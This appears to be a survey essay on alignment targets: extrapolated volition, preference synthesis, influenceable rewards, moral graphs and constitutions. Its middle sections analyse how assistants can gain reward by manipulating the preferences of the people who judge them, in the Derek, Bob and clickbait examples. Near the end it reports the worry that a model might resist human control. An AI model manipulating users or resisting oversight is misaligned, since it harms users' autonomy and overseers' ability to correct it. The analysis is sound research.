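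Yudkowsky's measures partly answer the philosophers' objections. If the outcome depends on the order of experiences, the AI can treat the differences as spread and hold back. If the extrapolated self is too alien, its wishes get less weight because of its distance, especially when they demand something rather than forbid it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but would probably justify stopping them from destroying it.

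The largest gap in the proposal is that Yudkowsky doesn't specify the extrapolation, which he calls "something complicated". Someone has to decide how to separate Fred's ideals from his rationalisations, and that decision requires a normative assumption that observation alone can't supply. The proposal lets the extrapolated people revise the procedure, but a starting procedure must first determine who those people are and what they would say. Agreement between runs is weak evidence that the result is right if every run inherits the same mistake from that starting procedure.

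Yudkowsky recommends much more restraint in everyday life. He advises accepting a friend's disagreement once the friend has heard the argument, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering. An assistant that followed this rule would tell the viewer how tired they are likely to be, then accept their answer.

### Combining the preferences a person already has

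Stuart Armstrong had helped prove that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they plan. In 2019 he proposed a less distant target, which was to combine the preferences a person has at about the present moment into one utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes this as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inference, while people supply the right assumptions and the method of synthesis.

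The raw material is partial preferences. These are comparisons a person makes in their own mental model of a situation, usually varying one thing and holding the rest constant, such as "I'd rather be rested than tired". Armstrong explicitly adopts the normative assumption that these comparisons count as preferences. The synthesis then has four main steps:

1. Find the partial preferences and their strengths, using brief hypothetical questions where necessary. Long conversations could create preferences that weren't there before.
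2. Group similar preferences and extend them to situations the person hasn't considered, giving less weight to those about extreme situations.
3. Put the preferences on a common scale and add them up according to their weights.
4. Adjust the weights using meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as "I wish I cared less about my phone".

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the order of work as sorting preferences by level, then combining them from the top down, so that a person's higher-level preferences can change how the lower-level ones combine.

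Suppose the viewer gives a weight of 4 to watching videos and 3 to being rested. Without the meta-preference about the phone, the synthesis favours watching. If the meta-preference halves the weight on videos, the synthesis favours sleep by 3 to 2. If it cuts that weight by only a fifth, the synthesis still favours videos by 3.2 to 3. The viewer wants to care less about videos but hasn't specified how much less, so the method has to measure the strength of that wish or supply a number.

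Armstrong accepts that the resulting utility function is constructed and that other reasonable methods would give somewhat different ones. He hopes they would all avoid disasters, because people strongly prefer to avoid them. His method corrects a person's factual errors but doesn't improve their character, so an evil person would get an evil utility function.

Nobody knows how to carry out the first step reliably. It requires identifying what an internal signal in someone's brain refers to, and people have never considered most of the situations in which a powerful AI might act. Preferences about the synthesis also cause trouble, since many people would reject any machine's account of what they really want simply because a machine had imposed it. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple made-up agent with contradictory preferences and finds there may be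 a cleaner way to combine them than the agenda's.

### Preferences that an assistant can change

Armstrong's method produces a utility function for one moment, but people may want something else later, partly because of what the AI has done. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

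Their model adds the person to the state of the environment. At each step the world is in a state s and the person in a cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. When the AI takes an action a, the probabilities of what follows are

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action can change both the world and the person who evaluates it. An ordinary reinforcement learning model could also include θ in the state, but the designer would still have to decide which θ evaluates each step. A manipulated person may approve of the manipulation.

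Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue it unless his assistant pushes him. Once he starts writing, he dislikes it, and if the assistant then leaves him alone, he stops and the ambition returns.

Suppose the assistant decides at the start of each of three months whether to push Derek to write. A month spent getting started has a reward of −1 for both the ambitious Derek and the unhappy one. Each full month of writing after that is worth 10 to the ambitious Derek and −10 to the unhappy one. A month in which he gives up halfway is worth 5 and −5 respectively, and a month without writing is worth 0 to both.

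| Assistant's policy | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by current preferences each month | Judged by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never push | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Push every month | **19** | −21 | −21 |
| Push for two months, then stop | 14 | −16 | **14** |

The figures in bold are the best achievable by any sequence of pushes. Under Derek's initial preferences, the best choice is to push every month, because he began by wanting to be a poet. Under his preferences at the time, it is never to push, because he is miserable whenever he writes. Under his final preferences, it is to push for two months and then stop, so that his ambition returns just in time for him to approve in retrospect. The assistant can therefore score well under this last rule by influencing the preferences used to judge it.

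We could instead give some weight to the preferences of each of Derek's selves, as Richard Pettigrew suggested in 2019 for people who choose on behalf of their changing selves. With these rewards, the assistant should push every month if the ambitious Derek gets more than 52.5% of the weight, and never if he gets less. This calculation assumes that 10 units mean the same to both selves, and we would still need a way to choose the weights.

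### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards shaping the final judge |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the person miserable |
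| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had without the AI | Can't aim to improve on that course, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with no influence on their preferences allowed | Often permits little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Ignores later harm and can still reward influence |
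| Privileged reward | One chosen reward function, such as an idealised one | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every one the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

They found that each rule either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The last rule accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. For Derek, this rules out any push, because the unhappy version of him objects.

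Developers may already be using some of these rules without choosing them. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over time resembles the real-time rule, since users click on what they want at that moment. RLHF resembles the final rule when raters judge an answer after reading it, because the answer may already have persuaded them. A system that learns a reward function once and then pursues it for a long time resembles the initial rule.

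Another example shows how the real-time rule can reward influence. Bob would prefer not to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want more. Before he changes, each step is worth 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. After he changes, each step of showing them is worth 100. Over two steps, showing them earns −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, showing them earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and leaving him alone earns 30, so the system shows them and changes what he wants.

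Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. Suppose an AI using the real-time rule can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another, in a simple environment where each action has only one possible outcome. If the AI plans far enough ahead, it will make the switch whenever the best average reward is higher afterward than it would be without the switch.

A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob, but it can increase the incentive for other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click immediately and reduces the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead isn't penalized for the lost trust. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is safe in every setting.

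Carroll and colleagues' examples are small and built by hand, and the AI in them knows exactly how people's preferences will change. The examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people often help friends in acceptable ways without having a theory of whose preferences count.

### The same numbers, a different verdict

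Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. She wants to be left alone, but a nudge from her AI trainer would get her to work out, and she would then want more nudges. Carroll and colleagues give her story exactly the same states, actions and rewards as Bob's, yet many people would say that the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

No rule that uses only those states, actions and rewards can agree with both judgments. An AI would also need to know, for example, that conspiracy theories are false or that Diana has long wanted to exercise more. A designer could add such facts to the model, but someone would first have to decide which facts make influence acceptable. Diana might reasonably object that she was tired and wanted to rest.

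### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and propose limits on how they do it. They criticise the rule of unambiguous improvement because inaction always satisfies it, so in practice it would often recommend doing nothing. In their model, the system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being under five constraints:

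- Inner coherence: the system may not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement: the person, looking back at the end, should not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: preferences may not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the system should not make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate.
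- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the system is about what a person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The constraint on beliefs can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because converting Bob gives him false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any. The constraint doesn't help Derek, who understands what a poet's life is like. Reflective endorsement would rule out pushing him every month, but because it also relies on his final judgment, it could allow the assistant to push for two months and then stop.

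To enforce bounded influence, the system measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under its own policy and under the baseline, and keeps the sum of these distances over time within a fixed budget. Suppose an assistant introduces the viewer to jazz and permanently moves their preferences by 0.1. This adds 0.1 to the total every week, using 1 unit of the budget over ten weeks and 10 units over a hundred, although the viewer changed only once. A fixed budget therefore becomes stricter over longer periods, even for changes the viewer welcomes. The formula also compares averages, so a policy equally likely to push someone's preferences in either of two opposite directions could appear to have no influence.

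Kanwal and Tran present a sketch and have not tested it on people or in simulation. They leave open how to measure preferences and conflict between them, how large each limit should be, and which baseline to use. They also say that the constraints are one possible set and reflect normative choices. Some other researchers have recently studied how people and AI systems adapt to each other, but Kanwal and Tran think most of that work describes the changes without offering a way to control them.

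The choice of baseline matters a great deal for someone like the late-night viewer. If the baseline is the viewer using a video app without an assistant, their preferences may already be drifting towards later nights. An assistant that helps reverse the drift would use up its influence budget, while one that lets it continue would use none. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is inadequate in cases such as addiction, where protecting a person's agency may require changing what they want. They suggest that the right baseline could depend on the setting, such as a human tutor for an educational assistant. For the viewer, a designer might choose a considerate friend, but would then have to decide how often that friend would tell the viewer to go to bed.

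## Are preferences the right thing to aim at?

A designer who asks what a considerate friend would do is no longer asking only what the viewer prefers. Friends have standards of their own, such as being honest and knowing when to leave someone alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that designers should aim AI systems at standards like these and treat preferences as evidence about what matters to people. They reject four assumptions that they find throughout alignment research:

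- People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, so researchers should design and analyse AI systems as agents that do so.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

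For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% never define values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% use utility maximisation. They drew the sample from papers that cite four influential works on training AI systems with human preferences, which makes high figures likely.

### One choice, two reasons

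Suppose Ana and Ben each cancel dinner with friends to stay at the office on 80% of evenings. With β at 1, the noisy-choice formula gives staying a reward 1.4 units higher than dinner for both, so an assistant that maximises this reward will keep both their evenings free for work. Ana will be glad of this, because she enjoys the work and wants to run the company one day. But Ben stays because he is afraid of a manager who notices who leaves early, and he needs help with raising the problem or finding another job. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about people who put career before relationships, whose choices look identical whether they act from ambition or social pressure.

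Their reasons also affect what they will do next. If the manager leaves, Ben will probably start going to dinner and Ana probably won't.

An economist could reply that Ana and Ben do have different preferences, since Ben would most like to have dinner without angering his manager. A utility function can represent this if its outcomes are detailed enough, but the observer has to know which details to include. Ben could mention his manager if asked, but an observer could infer the problem from his record of evenings only if the manager was sometimes away.

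Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options under separate concepts, such as friendship and security, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as they can, and then acts on whatever ranking emerges. Using this model means inferring more than a single reward function, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that choices alone may not be enough. They suggest also using what language models have learned about the meaning of words such as "helpful" and "healthy".

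### Choosing against one's own preference

People sometimes choose what they expect to leave them worse off because they think it is right. Amartya Sen called this commitment in the 1977 essay "Rational Fools", and distinguished it from sympathy. With sympathy, another person's suffering upsets you, so helping them makes you feel better too. You act from commitment when their suffering doesn't affect your own welfare but you act to stop it because you think it is wrong.

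In one of Sen's examples, a boy lets a friend choose between a large apple and a small one. The friend takes the large one, and the boy calls this unfair. The friend asks which he would have taken, and when he says the small one, the friend points out that he got it. The boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, although he wanted the large one. A machine that learned from his polite choices would keep giving him small apples.

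Sen suggested describing a person by several rankings, such as one for their own welfare and one for their moral views, along with a ranking of those rankings. Daniel Hausman instead defends a single ranking. He defines a preference as a comparison that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, including manners. On this definition, the polite boy prefers the small apple, although he would enjoy the large one more. A designer still has to decide whether an assistant should serve people's welfare or their overall judgment. If a user gives a tenth of their income to charity out of duty, an assistant that serves their welfare will look for ways to reduce the donation, while one that serves their overall judgment will set up the payment.

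### Hard choices

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may consider neither option better without considering them equally good. If the options were equally good, an extra $100 a year abroad would make moving the better choice, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent these preferences. It would have to give staying and moving the same score, and if the extra $100 raised the score for moving, moving would then score higher than staying.

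The philosopher Ruth Chang made this kind of argument in 2002 about a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. She thinks such options can still be compared. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor, and we can imagine improving the sculptor in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. It is hard to believe that one small step would suddenly make him impossible to compare with Mozart, so Chang says that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

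Chang also argues that someone whose options are on a par can commit to one of them and so create a reason for choosing it. If that is right, an assistant can't work out in advance which country the person should choose, because one of the reasons for the choice doesn't exist until they commit.

A sceptic can say that the person doesn't know which option is better. Observing choices would hardly settle this. If the extra $100 is worth 0.02 units to someone who was evenly split, the noisy-choice formula predicts that they will move 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. An observer would need tens of thousands of choices to detect the difference, far more than anyone makes about emigrating.

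### Rational agents without a utility function

Many alignment researchers have expected advanced AI systems to maximise expected utility, partly because an agent with gaps in its preferences seems easy to exploit. Suppose the person above holds an offer to move with the extra $100. A trader offers to swap it for staying, and they accept because they prefer neither. The trader then offers to swap staying for moving without the $100, and they accept again, ending up with something they consider strictly worse than what they started with.

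Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an agent can prevent this with a simple rule: never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. It then refuses the second swap. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends the exploitation argument, holds that a rational choice depends only on what is still possible, whereas this rule makes it depend on the past. But an AI system needs little more than a record of earlier offers to follow the rule, so the threat of exploitation alone is a weak reason to insist on complete preferences.

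Gaps in an assistant's preferences could even make it safer. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 5 for each email it drafts well and 3 for each software bug it fixes, and it maximises the total over months. It then has a reason to steer the user towards email. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant complete preferences within any fixed sequence of tasks, but no preference between different sequences. It would still try to fix bugs well, but would have no reason to influence which task came next. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

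### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or comfort and a single number can represent the trade-off. For an assistant that operates across someone's whole life, they propose the standard of a good assistant. It doesn't claim to be certain about what the person wants. It helps them understand a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, lets their values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others on their behalf.

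Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already use standards of this kind, since raters usually apply a company's criteria when they compare chatbot replies. If the raters' answers are evidence about a standard, the majority's preference isn't automatically decisive. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might still deserve a veto.

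They want the people a system affects to negotiate its standards, much as societies agree on rules of the road. The main alternative comes from a theorem by John Harsanyi. If each person and the AI system maximise expected utility with the same beliefs, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so people would have to agree on how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Agreeing on a limited set of rules seems easier. Where people haven't agreed, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use the rules those people would agree to. But predicting those rules requires a model of what each person wants and what they would give up for it, which brings back much of the original problem.

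Negotiation also takes time and organisation. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) supports involving affected groups. Nurses and doctors, for instance, have different professional priorities, which a developer could miss by pooling their answers. But Li warns that this approach puts the burden of articulating values on communities and could favour those that already have good institutions for doing so.

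### Values linked in a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect standards from the public along with the reasons behind them. They define a value as a set of criteria that people use to make choices and care about for their own sake. Someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

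They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot: what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do, how to handle a son who won't do his homework, or what weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant gave a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask what good the slogan protects, or when they had acted on a similar value. It summarised each participant's answers in a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. Almost all participants (97%) produced a card.

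GPT-4 also wrote stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that type of situation. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to hand them a list of viewpoints. The resulting moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

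To find the best values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other high-scoring values. Suppose people judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B. B and C have each won one comparison, but C scores higher because it inherits some of B's support. With PageRank's usual settings, A gets 18% of the total score, B 34% and C 47%. This assumes that people who judged B wiser than A would also accept C, although they may never have seen it.

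About 89% of participants considered the final graph fair, even if their value did not win. On the abortion question, a value called "informed autonomy", from a woman who had considered an abortion, ranked at the top under PageRank but slightly lower in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the method can find expertise without anyone naming experts in advance, though it is only one example.

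Some of the agreement may come from the method. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases. The cards also leave out what many people disagree about. A participant who believes abortion is murder may agree that the girl should consult people with more life experience and still think she must not have an abortion.

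The cards may also be less specific than intended. Participants endorsed 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own question and 38.3% of those from the other two. The researchers take this as a sign that the values generalise, but it could also mean that the cards are so broad that they fit both advice about abortion and a question about rioters' weapons. However, the researchers had picked cards related to each person's concerns, which would also make the two rates more similar.

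### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the moral graph, generalise the approach into what they call thick models of value. A thin description of a choice records only that someone preferred one option. A thick description includes enough about their reasons and circumstances to show whether a value or norm was behind the choice. They describe four ways to build this into a model:

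- Restrict what counts as a value, for instance by excluding things people want only as a means to something else, such as wealth.
- Connect each value or norm to real life, for instance by counting a rule as a norm only if a community accepts it in practice.
- Test whether it does the job of a value or norm, for instance whether people could justify it to one another.
- Require a new value to improve on an old one. Respect for the listener, for example, can explain when honesty should outweigh tact.

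Edelman and colleagues compare these rules to a grammar, which constrains how people express themselves but not what they express. The comparison understates how much the rules determine. They want to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions, so someone has to decide which of these the late-night viewer's videos reflect. They point out that economists face the same problem when they exclude choices made under suspect conditions. They also describe thick models as mostly theoretical so far, with few implementations.

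Their criticism of plain written principles is easier to test. Suppose a student asks an AI system that must "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, refusing helps them learn, and explaining the concepts does a little of both. The instruction doesn't settle which kind of help counts, so the system may interpret it differently from one case to the next.

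### Written principles

AI companies rely heavily on written principles. In the original version of constitutional AI, a language model compares outputs according to a short list of principles. Developers still train on comparisons, but the comparisons record which output better fits the principles instead of which one a human rater prefers.

Anthropic has since moved away from a simple list (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) is a long document that explains the reasons for most of its guidance, so the objection about unexplained principles applies to it less. Anthropic asks Claude to attend to what a user wants now, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally, and to the deeper goals behind the request. It also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives while giving weight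 to their long-term flourishing. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may just want the code, but someone who has said they want to learn programming may need a different kind of help.

OpenAI's approach gives more prominence to instructions. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Within those limits, OpenAI wants models to help users "make their own best decisions" without steering them, but also to question assumptions and offer criticism. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also tells models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, so a user's immediate wishes don't always prevail there either. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August revision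 clarified how models should handle false premises and relationships with teenagers.

Neither company provides a formula for weighing a user's immediate request against their long-term interests. If the viewer asks for another episode at midnight, a model has to judge whether to recommend one, mention the time, or do both. The developer can't check that judgment against a written rule, so it has to test how the model behaves.

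Some people think it is safer to give a model less room for such judgments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* reports that several acquaintances prefer OpenAI's strategy, which the commenter summarises as making models obey orders. They worry that a model with its own long-term goals might conclude that it should resist human control for the greater good. This is an argument for doing what people ask, even if their requests are a poor guide to what is good for them. The argument is weaker when a user asks for something harmful, and both OpenAI and Anthropic restrict what users can request.

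### Standards that fall behind

Any target can become outdated. In Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, three Google DeepMind researchers keep the idea that an assistant should learn its user's values, but ask what happens when those values need to change. In their model, V stands for the user's values, M for the assistant's picture of them and E for the values that would suit current conditions. At each step the assistant updates its picture by λ(V − M), while the user moves by

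α(M − V) + w(E − V),

leaving out social influence and random changes. Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience.

If conditions change at a steady speed v, these rules imply that the user eventually trails behind by

(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

Suppose v is 0.005 and w is 0.1, with values on a scale from −1 to 1. Without an assistant, the user trails by 0.05. With α at 0.2, the gap grows to 0.55 with a slow assistant (λ = 0.02) and to 0.10 with a faster one (λ = 0.2). The user may not notice the gap, because in this model people use an assistant more when its picture matches their values, even if both are out of date.

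Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend assistants that keep adapting. This partly supports learning from users, since frequent updates can fix much of what goes wrong when an assistant learns once and stops. The same concern applies to a moral graph or constitution that nobody revises. But their model assumes that some set of values best suits each moment, which is what people disagree about, and they tested it only in simulation.

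### What the critics still need from preferences

The argument from hard choices counts more against representing preferences with a single number than against using preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several ways to represent incomplete preferences, including rewards with more than one component. Suppose staying scores 8 for freedom and 3 for security, and moving scores 2 and 9. If one option beats another only when it scores at least as high on both and higher on one, neither beats the other. The extra $100 raises moving to 2 and 9.1, which beats moving without the money but still doesn't beat staying. An assistant with these preferences could recommend taking the money and leave the choice of country to the person.

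The case for agreed standards has a different problem, because someone has to find out what people agree to. The participants who built the moral graph answered an interviewer's questions and voted on stories. These stated views can depend on wording and on what the interviewer suggests, just as ratings of chatbot replies can. Asking about standards may still be an improvement, since people can discuss a standard before applying it to thousands of cases. But nobody has shown that people's views about standards are more stable than their views about outputs.

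Following people's preferences also protects them from others who claim to know better. DeepMind (2020) argued that AI systems should respond to people's underlying interests because their existing preferences can be badly compromised. That argument gives an assistant a good reason to help Ben, but it could also lead the assistant to decide that Ana's ambition is really social pressure and start accepting dinner invitations for her.

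Edelman and colleagues want people to be able to inspect and challenge an assistant's model of their values. A user named Ana could then read that she "values friendship but feels pressure to work" and reject that description. The assistant would have to decide whether to believe her, and if it respects her right to run her own life, it should usually accept what she says she wants.
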